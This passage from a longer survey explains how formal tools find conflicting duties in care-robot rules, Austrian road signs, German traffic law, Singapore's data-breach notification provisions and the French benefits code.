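- G4: when the patient asks for water, do not apply mouth gel within 1 minute.

Suppose the robot applies gel at minute 0, and at minute 1 the patient asks for water and the nurse orders another application of gel. G1 requires the robot to give water by minute 6, but G2 forbids water through minute 4 because of the first application, so the robot must give it after minute 4 and no later than minute 6. The second application is due by minute 4, and G4 forbids it through minute 2, so the robot must apply the gel after minute 2 and no later than minute 4. G2 then forbids water for 4 minutes after that application, which extends the ban past minute 6. The robot therefore has no way to comply from minute 1 onward.

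The test finds nothing wrong at minute 1 because the only ban on water then in force ends at minute 4, before the water is due. The ban that will block serving it doesn't exist yet, because the robot has not applied the gel a second time. To detect the problem, a checker would have to consider every permitted time for the gel and show that each one leads to a violation. Feng and colleagues say this is hard to express as a satisfiability query and leave it for future work.

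The printed version of the example mistakenly triggers all four rules at the same instant. G4's window includes that instant, so applying the gel then would already break G4. The version above applies the first gel a minute earlier, which fixes the error without changing the example's point.

The tool would still report a conflict between G1 and G2, but in a different situation. Suppose the patient asks for water at minute 1, and the robot applies gel at minute 3 without having served any. G1 requires water by minute 6, but G2 forbids it through minute 7. A designer may conclude from the report that the robot should serve water before it applies gel. That would avoid the reported situation, but not the one the tool missed, where gel applied earlier prevents the robot from serving water promptly. Even if better timing would avoid a reported conflict, another rule may prevent that timing, so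 designers should be careful about treating the conflict as harmless.

### Running two rules side by side

Calinescu and colleagues describe another method for SLEEC rules, which the toolkit SLEEC-TK automates. The method translates the rules into tock-CSP, a notation for processes that interact through shared events. An event called *tock* marks the passing of one unit of time. The model checker FDR then explores the states the processes can reach.

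In this notation, a deadline is a point at which a process allows no further tock until the required event has happened. A prohibition is a period in which a process does not allow the forbidden event. If one tock stands for a minute, ALMI's two rules can produce this sequence:

1. The person falls and does not assent, so R3 stops allowing calls.
2. One tock passes and the smoke alarm sounds, which gives R2 two more tocks before its deadline.
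3. Two tocks pass without a call.

At this point, R2 allows no further tock until the robot calls, and R3 doesn't allow a call, so the model is stuck. The sequence that led there is the witness. If the alarm sounds after three tocks instead, R2's deadline falls after the fifth tock, when R3 allows the call again.

An exhaustive search gives a strong result for the model it covers, but the model has to be small enough to search completely. A 4-minute ban takes 4 tocks if each stands for a minute and 240 if each stands for a second. A coarse unit keeps the model smaller, but the model then cannot represent events that fall between two tocks.

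The method also examines rules in pairs. Calinescu and colleagues define a conflict as two rules that no implementation of the agent can always obey together. The method can therefore miss a clash among three rules, such as when one requires a pill at noon, another allows the pill only with food and a third forbids food before one o'clock.

A search through every history could still hint at the conflict. Under just the food rule and the ban on early food, the model gets stuck if the robot gives the pill at noon, because food is then both due and forbidden. Any two rules can cause this if one requires an event while the other forbids it. With only these two rules, the robot can avoid the problem by not giving the pill, but the third rule removes that option. A checker that ignores such avoidable cases will miss the conflict, while one that reports them all will give its users many harmless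 cases to sort through.

LEGOS-SLEEC avoids this problem for vacuous conflicts because it always includes the whole rule set. The process model's advantage is that it represents an agent's step-by-step behaviour. Calinescu and colleagues present the two methods as complementary, and a team with a small rule set has good reason to run both.

### From a contradiction back to the clauses

An answer of "unsatisfiable" does not tell a nurse or a lawyer which rule to change. LEGOS-SLEEC gets this information from the solver's proof. For a situational conflict, the tool first takes the history that the solver found. It then adds that history to the rules as a set of facts and runs the solver again. Because the history has no lawful continuation, the second run ends in a contradiction. For ALMI, a simplified version of the proof would look like this:

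| Step | Statement | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call follows every alarm within 2 minutes | rule R2 |
| 2 | No call happens within 4 minutes of a fall without assent | rule R3 |
| 3 | The person falls at minute 0 without assenting, and the alarm sounds at minute 1 | the history |
| 4 | A call happens between minutes 1 and 3 | steps 1 and 3 |
| 5 | No call happens between minutes 0 and 4 | steps 2 and 3 |
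| 6 | Contradiction | steps 4 and 5 |

The tool works backward from the contradiction and keeps only the steps needed to derive it. It can check a logical step by using a solver to test whether the premises can all be true while the conclusion is false. If they can't, the step is valid, and the solver can also identify which premises it used. For example, a proof might derive *A* > *C* from *A* > *B*, *B* > *C* and *C* > 5. The derivation doesn't need *C* > 5, so the tool drops that premise.

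During translation, the tool records which part of each formula came from which part of a rule. It can therefore highlight the triggers, conditions, responses and time limits that lead to the contradiction. Here, those are the alarm, the call and the 2-minute limit in R2, and the fall, the lack of assent and the 4-minute ban in R3. R3's duty to call when the person does assent doesn't contribute to the contradiction, nor does R1, the rule about mealtimes.

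A proof gives one reason why the history has no lawful continuation, but there may be others. If another rule also forbade the call, the proof might use only R3, and the robot would still be stuck after the designers repaired R3. They therefore need to rerun the check after every change.

Users need the history as well as the highlighted clauses. Without the history, someone who sees R2 and R3 side by side might think they always contradict each other and delete one, although the robot can obey both after most falls and fires. The history shows how narrow the problem is and lets people judge whether it could happen. But the history alone is hard to interpret, because nobody has broken a rule in it yet. The highlighted clauses explain why every later course of action would break one.

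FDR's output has a similar problem. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes its counterexamples as difficult for non-technical readers, who have to follow a string of events and count the tocks between them. The paper's tool uses a large language model to help explain them. These explanations may be easier to read than highlighted clauses, but they aren't backed by a proof, so someone should check them against the original sequence.

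Too much detail can also hide the cause of a conflict. The first version of LEGOS-SLEEC listed the value of every measure at each instant of the history. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) changed the tool to show only the measures that appear in the triggers or defeaters of the conflicting rules. For a conflict in ALMI's rules, this reduced the list from 15 measures to 3.

Kolyakov and colleagues tested the shorter reports with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor, who each resolved one situational conflict with the old version and a different one with the new version. All four were faster with the new version, by between 23 and 60 percent. Two started with the old version and two with the new one, so practice can't explain the whole difference. But the new version also completed rule text automatically as people typed, and the researchers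 acknowledge that this saved some of the time. With only four people and different conflicts for each version, the experiment is weak evidence that shorter reports help, and it gives no reliable estimate of how much.

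## What formalizing traffic law has uncovered

A checker examines an encoding of the law, so when it reports a conflict, someone still has to find the fault behind it. The traffic law itself may require something that it also forbids, or it may rely on an undefined term, such as "dense traffic". The road authority may have put up the wrong signs, or the encoding may misstate a sound rule. The source of the fault determines whether the legislature, the road authority or the programmer has to fix it.

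### Signs and orders on Austrian streets

In Austria, a new speed limit starts with a traffic regulation order, a document in which an authority describes the restriction it wants. The order binds drivers only once the matching signs are in place. Officials therefore record each restriction twice, in the order and on the signs, and the two may not match. Beck, Eiter and Krennwallner (2012), in *Inconsistency Management for Traffic Regulations*, developed a method for finding such errors. They worked with PRISMA solutions, the company behind the software that officials in Vienna and Lower Austria use to manage their signs.

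The method represents a street map as a graph of points joined by arrows. Each arrow is either a stretch of lane or a move at a junction (left, right, straight on or a U-turn). Orders apply to arrows, and signs stand at points. One set of rules translates both orders and signs into effects, such as "the maximum speed on this stretch is 30 km/h", so the program can compare them directly. Another set derives conflicts from the effects.

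Suppose an authority orders a 30 km/h limit on a street that passes the mouth of a side street. Drivers who turn in from the side street don't see the sign where the limit starts, so the authority has to put a second start sign just after the junction. It also has to put an end sign where the limit stops. If the second start sign is missing, the limit lapses at the junction, and the program reports two conflicts: the limit stops at the junction without an end sign, and the end sign further on has no limit to end.

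The fault here is in the posted signs. Drivers can use it to challenge speeding tickets, and after an accident the authority may be held responsible for the missing sign. But it isn't a latent conflict, because a driver who stays at 30 km/h breaks no rule whichever limit applies.

Beck and colleagues' other main example is a loop. Signs at four junctions around a block each require drivers to turn left, so drivers who obey them keep circling the block. The program marks a point as having no way out if drivers can reach it from the rest of the network but can't get back. It reports the loop even though a real driver could turn round in the middle of a street. Such turns are deliberately left out of the map because nobody should need one to escape.

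The driver in the loop always has a lawful next move but can never leave without disobeying a sign. If an automated car had to obey all four signs and also reach an address outside the loop, it could not do both. The loop therefore counts as a conflict only if the encoding treats reaching the destination as a requirement.

Beck's thesis *Inconsistency Management for Traffic Regulations* (2013) extends the earlier paper of the same title. It draws on an analysis of about 150 scenarios and 30 traffic measures, the restrictions that orders impose. Some of the errors it describes do leave a driver with no lawful way forward. For example, a sign may require a left turn into a street with a No Entry sign. Or a junction may have a No Left Turn sign, which also bans U-turns, while No Entry signs close the streets straight ahead and to the right. Removing any one of these three signs would give the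 driver somewhere to go.

Many of the other errors are wrong or missing entries in the records:

- a No Left Turn sign at a junction that has no street on the left
- a priority road whose side streets have no Stop or Give Way sign
- a highway that runs through a residential area, which Austrian law doesn't allow
- two different speed limits on the same lane
- an order without signs, which binds nobody, or a sign without an order, which has no legal backing

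Beck also describes a fault in the officials' software, which ignored existing signs. When a 40 km/h limit directly follows a 30 km/h limit, the 40 sign already ends the lower limit, but the software would have proposed another sign there to end it.

### Finding the cause and choosing a repair

Both works use answer set programming (ASP). The programmer writes rules about what follows from what, and a solver computes the sets of facts that fit them. In words, the loop test uses the rule "a point has no way out if it has a way in and *not* a way out". In ASP, "not" means that the program cannot derive the statement. This suits traffic signs, because drivers may take any turn that no sign forbids, and a new sign can overturn an earlier conclusion. ASP can also define what is reachable through any number of junctions, which ordinary first-order logic cannot do in general.

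To diagnose a conflict, the program looks for the smallest set of signs and orders that produces it. For the loop, this set consists of the four left-turn signs. It excludes any speed limits along the way, since the loop exists without them.

A diagnosis can only select causes from what is in the data, so the program cannot identify the missing speed sign as the real cause. Instead, it attributes the unfinished limit to the start sign before the junction and treats the pointless end sign as its own cause, although both signs are where they should be.

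In a separate repair task, the program looks for the fewest signs and orders to add or remove so that no conflicts remain. At the T-junction, adding the second start sign resolves both conflicts. In the loop, removing the left-turn sign at any of three junctions is enough. At the fourth, No Entry signs block the other directions, so removing the left-turn sign there would only allow drivers to leave by a U-turn. Beck and colleagues suggest calling that a weak loop and letting traffic experts decide whether the program should report it.

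Another way to repair the T-junction with a single sign is to ban right turns out of the side street. Nobody can then join the street without seeing the first speed sign, and the limit continues past the junction. This makes the signs consistent, but they ban a turn that no order bans. Beck and colleagues therefore define a strict repair, after which the signs and the orders must have the same effects.

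Even a strict repair can be wrong. In one of Beck's examples, the signs for a 30 km/h limit are correct, but the order is missing from the database. The map divides the street into three stretches, so restoring the order counts as three changes. The program finds a repair with only two changes, which removes the first start sign and adds an order for the last stretch. The records then agree, but most of the speed limit is gone. In the reverse case, with an order but no signs, the program finds four repairs of three changes each, including one that puts up the correct signs and one that deletes the whole order.

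The remedy is to tell the program which record to trust. If the signs are reliable, the program can be allowed only to add orders, and in the first example it then restores the whole order. Officials can also set priorities. Beck gives an example in which orders for 30 and 40 km/h overlap and the signs match only one of them. Five strict repairs tie for the fewest changes, but only one remains when avoiding changes to orders takes priority over limiting changes to signs. The program can list consistent outcomes, but someone who knows how the records came about has to decide which one the authority intended.

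### The cost of checking signs, and the missing field test

Beck also analyzes how hard these tasks are in the worst case. Of the kinds of logic he considers, the easiest are ASP programs where no statement depends, directly or indirectly, on its own negation. If there is also a fixed cap on how many objects one statement can relate, checking consistency is P<sup>NP</sup>-complete, so a program could do it in a polynomial number of steps if it got instant answers to problems such as satisfiability. Deciding whether an acceptable repair exists is one level harder (Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete), because the program has to search through possible sets of changes and check the result of each. Without the cap, both tasks can take exponential time.

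The cap is realistic for street signs. The statements in the examples relate only a few things, such as a kind of turn and the two points it connects. With the cap, checking signs is no harder than checking LTL rules for satisfiability, partly because the map is finite and the signs don't change over time.

Repairs are more likely to cause trouble in practice. With 10 possible positions and 30 types of sign, there are 300 signs the program could add and 44,850 pairs of signs. The program also combines repairs for conflicts in different parts of town. If four distant junctions each have five possible repairs, it currently lists 625 combinations, although an official needs to look at only 20 repairs. Beck proposes separating unrelated conflicts first, but leaves the method to future work.

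Neither work reports a test on real streets. The 2012 paper mentions encouraging experiments on synthetic scenarios, and the thesis postpones evaluation on real data until users of the software have entered enough of it. The catalogue of errors therefore shows what can go wrong, but not how often it does in practice.

A field test would also need a richer model. The existing one has a single lane in each direction and no roundabouts, and it can't represent signs that apply only to some vehicles. Such signs can create conflicts. For example, a 60 km/h limit followed by an 80 km/h limit for trucks should raise an alarm because it would let trucks go faster than cars, while an 80 km/h limit followed by a 60 km/h limit for trucks is fine. Someone also has to decide how many metres past a junction a sign can stand and still count as directly after it.

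### Undefined terms in the German code

Rules about driving are harder to encode than signs because they depend on what other drivers do. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) studied the rules for dual carriageways, such as motorways, in the German road traffic code (StVO). They split each rule into a condition and a required behaviour, and added to the condition that none of the rule's exceptions applies. They then wrote each rule in linear temporal logic as "always, if this condition holds, this behaviour follows".

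The ban on overtaking on the right, for example, has exceptions for diverging lanes, acceleration lanes, dense traffic and built-up areas, but the last exception doesn't apply on motorways. The condition for the ban therefore has to include "(not in a built-up area, or on a motorway)". Without the brackets, the usual reading of such a formula would make "on a motorway" sufficient by itself, and the rule would forbid passing on the right there even from an acceleration lane or in a traffic jam.

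Esterle and colleagues encoded six rules this way and left lane choice and right of way for later. Several terms had no usable definition, so they turned to court rulings or chose values themselves:

| Term in the code | What was missing | What they used |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | an explicit definition | passing another vehicle, as courts have ruled |
| "Substantially higher" speed when overtaking | a figure for cars | 10 km/h, from a ruling on trucks |
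| Dense traffic | a figure that a vehicle could use | at least 8 other vehicles within 20 m |
| Speeding up while being overtaken | a threshold | acceleration above 0.5 m/s² with a vehicle within 3 m on the left |

These choices affect which rules apply. With two lanes, their definition of dense traffic means nine vehicles on roughly 40 metres of road, or about one every 9 metres in each lane, which is close to a standstill. In traffic that many drivers would call dense, the exception would not apply, and a car that passed slower traffic on its left would break the encoded rule. The law sets no figure, so a different one would be just as defensible.

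Filling a gap can also remove part of a rule. The code requires drivers to return to the right as soon as possible after overtaking. Because this duty has many exceptions, Esterle and colleagues relaxed it to a ban on returning before there is a safe distance. This removes a possible conflict with reasons to stay left and makes the rule set easier to satisfy, but it also creates a gap, because a car that never returns to the right now breaks no rule.

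### The merge

Esterle and colleagues also identify a contradiction in the code itself. On motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way. But where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let the others in one by one just before the road narrows (a zipper merge). The code doesn't make the zipper merge an exception to the right of way, so if the entry lane of a motorway counts as a lane that ends, both rules apply there. Esterle and colleagues want a future version of the code to clarify this.

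Even so, everyone can comply with both rules. The right of way is a permission, so it doesn't oblige a driver to go first. A driver on the main carriageway can leave a gap, and the merging driver can wait for it.

The difficulty arises when nobody leaves a gap. The merging driver isn't allowed to force a way in, and after a crash the two drivers often share the blame. The remaining option is to wait at the end of the lane, but the code also bans stopping on motorways. Taken literally, these rules leave the merging driver no way to comply, although only the driver who left no gap has done anything wrong. A court would probably not treat forced waiting as forbidden stopping, which would remove the conflict. An automated vehicle needs that interpretation encoded in its rules beforehand.

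### Nine traffic rules as charts

Esterle and colleagues found the merge problem by reading the code. *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (Becker, 2024) describes an automatic search for conflicts. Becker, who works at the German Aerospace Center, took highway rules from Esterle's later doctoral thesis so that his own expectations wouldn't shape the test. He left out rules that don't apply on two-lane highways and translated the rest into nine Traffic Sequence Charts.

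A Traffic Sequence Chart is a sequence of pictures with an exact mathematical meaning. Each picture shows cars and lanes from above, and their positions stand for constraints, such as one car being more than 5 metres behind another. A chart that expresses a rule has three parts. The history shows what must have happened for the rule to apply, the future shows what happens next, and the consequence shows what must be true at the same time as the future.

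For a single chart, the checker tests whether any drive contains the history, the future and the consequence. As in the test for vacuous conflicts, the drive has to trigger the rule at least once. For several charts, the checker first tests whether they can all be active at once and, if so, whether their consequences can also hold together.

One chart in each group has to be innermost, meaning its future lies within the futures of the others. Time limits can prevent a chart from being innermost, so the checker tries each chart in turn. With nine charts, each can be combined with any of the 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 selections from the other eight, giving 9 × 256 = 2,304 cases.

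The checker skips most groups of charts. Once it finds charts that can't be active together, it doesn't need to examine larger groups that contain them, because adding more charts won't remove the conflict. Only 467 cases, about 20 percent, went to the solver, which never examined more than three charts at once. The analysis took about 1 minute and 20 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

#### Approximating the movement of cars

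Cars move in curves and their speed changes continuously, so an exact search takes a great deal of computation. Becker instead uses two simpler models of movement, one too strict and the other too loose.

The strict model builds a car's path from Bézier curves, smooth curves whose shape depends on a few control points. Each piece of the curve stays within the polygon formed by its control points, so the solver can check simple constraints on those points instead of checking every position along the curve. Other constraints limit how sharply the car can turn and keep sideways acceleration below 0.4 g. According to a standard model of vehicle movement, a real car could follow any drive found in the strict model. But the strict model misses some possible drives, partly because Becker limited it to ten steps of 3 seconds.

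The loose model checks positions only at separate moments and places few limits on what happens between them, so a whole overtaking manoeuvre can take place in a single step. Because the model includes every physically possible drive, along with some impossible ones, no suitable drive exists if the model doesn't contain one.

Becker uses each model for the question it can answer reliably. For a group of charts, the checker reports a conflict only if both of these conditions hold:

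1. The strict model contains a drive in which all the charts are active at once, so the situation can really occur.
2. The loose model contains no drive in which their consequences also hold, so no real car could satisfy them all.

(The paper's text swaps the two charts used for these tests, but the algorithm only makes sense in this order.) If the program is correct, an exact method would confirm every conflict the program reports.

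The checker misses some conflicts because its model puts so few limits on how a car can move. Suppose one rule lets a car travel at 100 km/h and another requires it to stop within 20 metres. A real car couldn't do both, but a car in the model may be able to. Becker accepts this because early specifications are incomplete anyway, and engineers at that stage benefit more from reliable warnings than from a full list of conflicts.

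#### The conflicts it found

The checker reported that three of the nine charts conflict in pairs. One is the rule to keep right, and the other two concern lane changes, including the ban on overtaking on the right. The conflict is vacuous because the encoded keep-right rule forbids every lane except the right one, which means a rule about changing lanes can never apply without breaching it.

This conflict comes from the encoding, not from the StVO itself. The StVO requires drivers to keep as far to the right as possible, but it makes exceptions for dense traffic and for some roads with several lanes, and its rules on overtaking assume that drivers use the left lane. Unlike ALMI when faced with both a fall and a fire, a car could still obey all nine rules by staying in the right lane behind slower traffic and never overtaking.

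The two lane-change rules conflict for a different reason. In the chart for overtaking on the right, the trigger is the forbidden manoeuvre and the consequence is the exception, so the chart requires any car overtaking on the right to be on an acceleration lane. Becker points out that this is logically correct but goes against the intended use of the charts. The checker assumes that every trigger will happen and that the car must then react to it. Here the trigger is the car's own choice, and a car that never overtakes on the right avoids the problem. The checker reports a conflict, even though the choice of format is harmless, because it doesn't distinguish between what the car controls and what its surroundings control.

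The case study found two encoding problems and no conflict in the law. In a second experiment, Becker checked a specification written by a student employee with no expertise in formal methods. The checker was especially good at finding spatial constraints that no scene could satisfy and sequences of pictures that no traffic could follow. Becker notes that the most common fault is a jump between two pictures that would require a car to teleport. These results support using such a checker to debug encodings. They are weak evidence of how many conflicts a traffic code contains, because nine rules are a small sample and the method looks for only one drive that satisfies the rules, assuming every other driver cooperates.

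### Exceptions that the encoding has to spell out

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues present nine rules for German motorways. They combined the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Before writing any formulas, they restated each rule precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. The formulas use metric temporal logic, which adds time intervals to operators such as "always" and "at some point in the future".

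Maierhofer and colleagues explain that traffic law is often vague because courts have to decide cases with little evidence. Vague wording also prevents conflicts. For example, the StVO forbids drivers to impede traffic by travelling too slowly "without good reason", and fog is a good reason. In the encoding, a car with no vehicle ahead should drive at its maximum allowed speed or at the speed suggested for the road. Another rule limits its speed to what is safe given how far it can see. These two rules are compatible in fog if the maximum allowed speed accounts for visibility. If the encoding instead used the suggested speed for an empty motorway, the car would have to drive both fast and slowly in fog.

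In other places, the encoding resolves a conflict explicitly. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second and needs a gap of at least 30 metres to allow for a one-second reaction time. Another car cuts in 15 metres ahead. The first car cannot restore the gap instantly, so a rule that always required a safe distance would make it break the law because of the other driver's action. Maierhofer and colleagues suspend the rule for a set time after the other car starts to cut in, to let the first car restore the gap. Their rule against unnecessary hard braking also has an exception for cars whose safe distance has been violated.

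The ban on stopping has a narrower exception. A car may stand still only in congestion or when the vehicle directly ahead is standing still. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the whole width of an otherwise empty motorway. The first car to arrive isn't in congestion and has no vehicle ahead of it, so it must not stand still. Another rule forbids turning round or reversing. Unless the encoding counts a tree as a standing vehicle, the car can comply only by driving into the tree. Nobody would read the StVO this way, so the fault would be in the encoding, which omits that "stopping" ordinarily means choosing to stop.

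The rule about entering vehicles has a less obvious problem. Under this rule, a car must not move into the rightmost lane while a vehicle ahead is about to enter from an access ramp. The printed formula expresses "move into the rightmost lane" as "not be in that lane now and be in it at some point in the future", with no time limit before the end of the recorded drive. If a car in the middle lane approaches a ramp from which another vehicle then enters, the formula, taken literally, forbids the car to use the right lane for the rest of the drive. The car couldn't return to the right after overtaking, as the StVO requires, or cross the right lane to reach an exit. A time limit of a few seconds would fix this.

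The same formula also refers to whether the vehicle on the ramp will later be on the main carriageway. A program can check this in a finished recording, but the information isn't available to a car on the road, which has to assume that every vehicle on the ramp will enter. That is safe, but it would cause a problem if another rule required the car to move right whenever nobody was going to enter, because the car would then need information about the future, like the robot in the consent-form example.

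Sorted by the location of the fault, the main findings look like this:

| Finding | Location of the fault | Can the driver comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing 30 km/h sign after a junction | posted signs | yes, by staying at 30 km/h |
| Four mandatory left turns | posted signs | yes, by circling forever |
| Mandatory turn into a closed street | posted signs | not by driving on |
| No figure for dense traffic | definitions | depends on the figure chosen |
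| Right of way and zipper merge | the law | yes, if another driver leaves a gap |
| Keep right and lane changes | encoding | yes, by never changing lanes |
| Stopping ban at a fully blocked road | encoding | no |
| Unlimited ban on returning to the right lane | encoding | not if the car must also keep right |

Only one of these faults is in the wording of the law, and drivers who cooperate can still comply with it. The projects may have missed many other conflicts in traffic codes, because they encoded only selected rules, and people who translate a rule tend to settle its ambiguities as they go. Esterle and colleagues left out right of way and lane choice, where exceptions and priorities matter most. There is stronger evidence of errors in the encodings, which turned up even in small sets of rules encoded by specialists.

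### Comparing rules with recorded traffic

Recorded drives are another way to test an encoding. Esterle and colleagues ran their six rules on recordings from two busy merging areas, one in Germany and one in China. About 1 percent of vehicles in the German recording broke the zipper rule, and more than 2 percent in the Chinese one. In both recordings, roughly a quarter of lane changes left too little distance to the vehicle behind. German drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8 percent of the time, and Chinese drivers about 4 percent.

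These figures depend heavily on the encoding. Esterle and colleagues found many more violations of the safe distance than an earlier study, and they attribute the increase to including a reaction time in the calculation. They also measured the Chinese drivers against German rules, so some of the difference may reflect different laws or customs.

The recordings did help to correct the encoding. If nearly everyone breaks a rule whenever it applies, Esterle and colleagues suspect an error in the formula rather than mass lawbreaking, and they used the results to adjust their definitions step by step. This works best for rules that are too strict, because a rule that is too lax, such as the relaxed duty to return to the right, produces few violations and so goes unnoticed.

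Maierhofer and colleagues also evaluated their rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. But neither team's monitors can establish a latent conflict, because they check only what a driver did, and a conflict depends on everything the driver could have done instead. For example, a driver who follows too closely has usually chosen to, and could have obeyed the rule by slowing down earlier.

A drive that breaks none of the rules is more informative, because it proves that a compliant course existed in that situation. For drives that break a rule, a solver could start from the moment before each violation and search for a course that obeys every rule. If it found none, the recording would show a conflict that someone had actually met on the road, which the synthetic scenarios do not.

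## What formalizing statutes, regulations and contracts has uncovered

People have tried to turn much more of the law than traffic codes into programs. In the best-known early attempt, in 1986, Marek Sergot and colleagues wrote much of the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program. One provision makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if a parent was a citizen or settled there at the time. The program stored this as a conclusion with conditions, and worked backward from a question about a person to the facts needed to answer it. Provisions like this define a status but don't require or forbid any action. Two of them could conflict over whether someone is a citizen, but they couldn't leave that person without a lawful action.

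Listenmaa, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *An NLG pipeline for a legal expert system*, trace the "rules as code" movement back to this early work. Its supporters want to encode a law once and use the encoding for many purposes, including advising the public and checking for consistency. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) says that legal encodings a program can reason about are still relatively rare, and that the tax codes formalized in recent years have complicated conditions but little of the timing found in privacy law. ALMI's smoke-alarm conflict depended on timing, so privacy law is a more promising place than tax law to look for conflicting duties.

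### Data breaches in Singapore

Section 26D of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act 2012 contains both a duty to tell people about a data breach and a ban on telling them. An organisation that assesses a breach as notifiable must tell the regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission, within 3 calendar days after the day of that assessment. It must also tell the people affected, "on or after" telling the Commission, if the breach is of a certain kind. But subsection (6) forbids it to tell them if the Commission or a prescribed law enforcement agency instructs it not to.

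Suppose a company tells the Commission about a breach on Tuesday and plans to write to its customers on Thursday. On Wednesday the police instruct it not to, and the instruction stays in force for a month. The company complies by not writing, although subsection (2) imposes a duty to write. That duty begins with the words "Subject to subsections (5), (6) and (7)", so the ban in subsection (6) cancels it.

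An encoding can easily lose this. A SLEEC rule triggered by the notice to the Commission would check for exceptions only at that moment, on Tuesday. There would be no instruction yet, so the duty would remain in force and conflict with the ban on Wednesday. The Act doesn't tie "subject to" to a particular moment, so the fault would be in the encoding. *Formally Ensuring the Permissibility of Obligations in Security and Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, 2013) studies the general problem for American privacy rules, such as those on medical records. These rules restrict what an organisation may do based on past events and also create future duties, so an organisation may take on a duty that it won't be allowed to carry out when it falls due.

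Whether the faulty encoding produces a conflict also depends on the deadline for telling customers, which sources describe differently. Section 26D sets no limit in days for telling them. In Baker McKenzie's *Breach Notification Requirements*, a law firm's summary, the deadline is "as soon as practicable". L4 Documentation's *Data Breach Notification Example* describes an encoding of the provisions in L4, a language for drafting laws and contracts, and gives a limit of 3 days, but section 26D sets that limit only for telling the Commission.

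| Time limit for telling customers | Where it comes from | Effect of a one-month ban if the encoding keeps the duty alive |
|---|---|---|
| none stated | section 26D(2) | the company can write after the ban ends |
| as soon as practicable | Baker McKenzie | depends on whether a forbidden letter counts as practicable |
| 3 days | L4 Documentation | the company has no way to comply |

The L4 example also departs from the official text on delays. Under the example, a late organisation must notify the people affected and explain the delay to the Commission. The *Personal Data Protection (Notification of Data Breaches) Regulations 2021* require an explanation when the notice to the Commission itself is late. These differences matter even if they cause no conflict, because the example is meant to guide laypeople through their obligations.

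The L4 researchers also modelled part of the Act as timed automata, which are diagrams of states with clocks that limit when each step can happen. A model checker can work out which orders of events such diagrams allow. *Compliance through model checking* (Mahajan, Strecker and colleagues, 2022) presents this as a case study and derives from it requirements for a language and a verification framework. Its abstract doesn't mention an ordering in which an organisation is both required to notify people and barred from doing so, and the L4 example doesn't report one either, so neither is evidence that the project discovered a real clash of duties.

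The Regulations require the company's notice to the Commission to include its plans for informing the people affected, which gives the Commission a chance to object. But "on or after" allows the company to send the notice and the letters at the same time. If it writes to its customers on Tuesday and the Commission forbids the letters on Wednesday, the ban comes too late to keep the breach quiet during an investigation. The company has broken no rule, since nobody had forbidden the letters when it sent them. The dressing robot's curtain rule has a similar gap. A compulsory waiting period would close this one, but it would delay a warning to people whose data may already be in criminal hands.

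Other duties make the section harder to encode. Under subsection (8), an organisation that notifies people as required doesn't breach a duty of secrecy just by doing so. Under subsection (9), the duties to notify apply alongside other laws that require notification, but the subsection doesn't mention the ban. Suppose another statute requires a bank to tell its customers about a leak within 5 days, and the police have told the bank to keep quiet. Section 26D(6) forbids notifying people "in accordance with subsection (2)". On a narrow reading, a letter sent under the other statute falls outside the ban, and the bank can send it. On a broad reading, the ban covers any letter about the breach, and the bank can't comply with both laws. An encoding with a single event called "notify customer" adopts the broad reading, perhaps without anyone noticing that there was a choice.

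L4 can also check rules that define something. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) explains that an L4 encoding may include assertions for the system to prove, such as that the speed rules give only one maximum speed for the same car, day and road. Suppose one rule sets a limit of 90 km/h for cars and another sets 110 km/h for sports cars. A sports car is also a car, so it has two limits unless one rule overrides the other. The assertion would fail, even though a driver could obey both rules by staying under the lower limit, and the drafters would learn that they had forgotten to say which rule takes priority.

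### Benefits and exceptions in France

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed Catala, a programming language for statutes, to follow the way statutes state a general case and then its exceptions. To work out an amount, a Catala program checks the exceptions first. If none applies, it uses the general case. If one applies, it uses that exception. If two apply and nobody has ranked them, the program stops and reports a conflict.

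A benefit might pay €100 a month, with one exception that halves it for parents who share custody and another that sets it at €80 for families living overseas. A family overseas with shared custody could be owed €50, €80 or perhaps €40, depending on how the exceptions combine. The program stops because the law, as encoded, doesn't determine the amount. An official who has to pay the family has a different problem from ALMI's, because one of the amounts may well be correct and the official can't tell which.

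When Merigoux and colleagues encoded French family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation that made it depart from the law. For families who depend on the money, this may matter more than a conflict that arises only after an unusual series of events. They also report that the work led to a better understanding of what the legislature intended, because it made lawyers and programmers discuss the text in detail. This is plausible, but it is the team's observation about its own method.

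Encoding a law in Catala was unlikely to uncover conflicting duties, because the language was designed to calculate results. *Closing the Loop* (2026) extends Catala with obligations, permissions, prohibitions and time operators to form a language called λ<sub>law</sub>. An encoding can then state that someone must file a form by a certain date, so a checker can look for conflicts between such rules.

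Whether two rules conflict can also depend on how dates are rounded. A month after 31 January might mean 28 February or 1 March. Suppose an applicant must file a form within one month of 31 January, and another rule forbids filing before March. The applicant can file on 1 March if the month ends that day, but can't comply if it ends on 28 February. *Closing the Loop* makes date rounding explicit in the language. The choice between the two dates remains a legal question, and a checker that reports a conflict under only one convention has found an ambiguity in the rules.

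### Two compatible rules and a parking meter

Some rules are compatible in general and clash only because of a fact about one place or person. Robaldo and Pozzato (2024), in *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web*, give an example with parking in Sketty, a district of Swansea:

- Anyone who parks in a parking spot must pay £3 at its meter.
- It is forbidden to pay in cash.
- The meter in Sketty accepts only cash.

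The conflict depends on the third statement, which is a fact about a machine. Without it, drivers could pay by card. Once John parks in Sketty, he must either break the ban on cash or leave the £3 unpaid. To represent this, an encoding has to separate the act of paying from the means of payment. Many logics of obligation treat a whole statement such as "John pays" as one indivisible symbol, so "pay" and "pay in cash" become two unrelated symbols.

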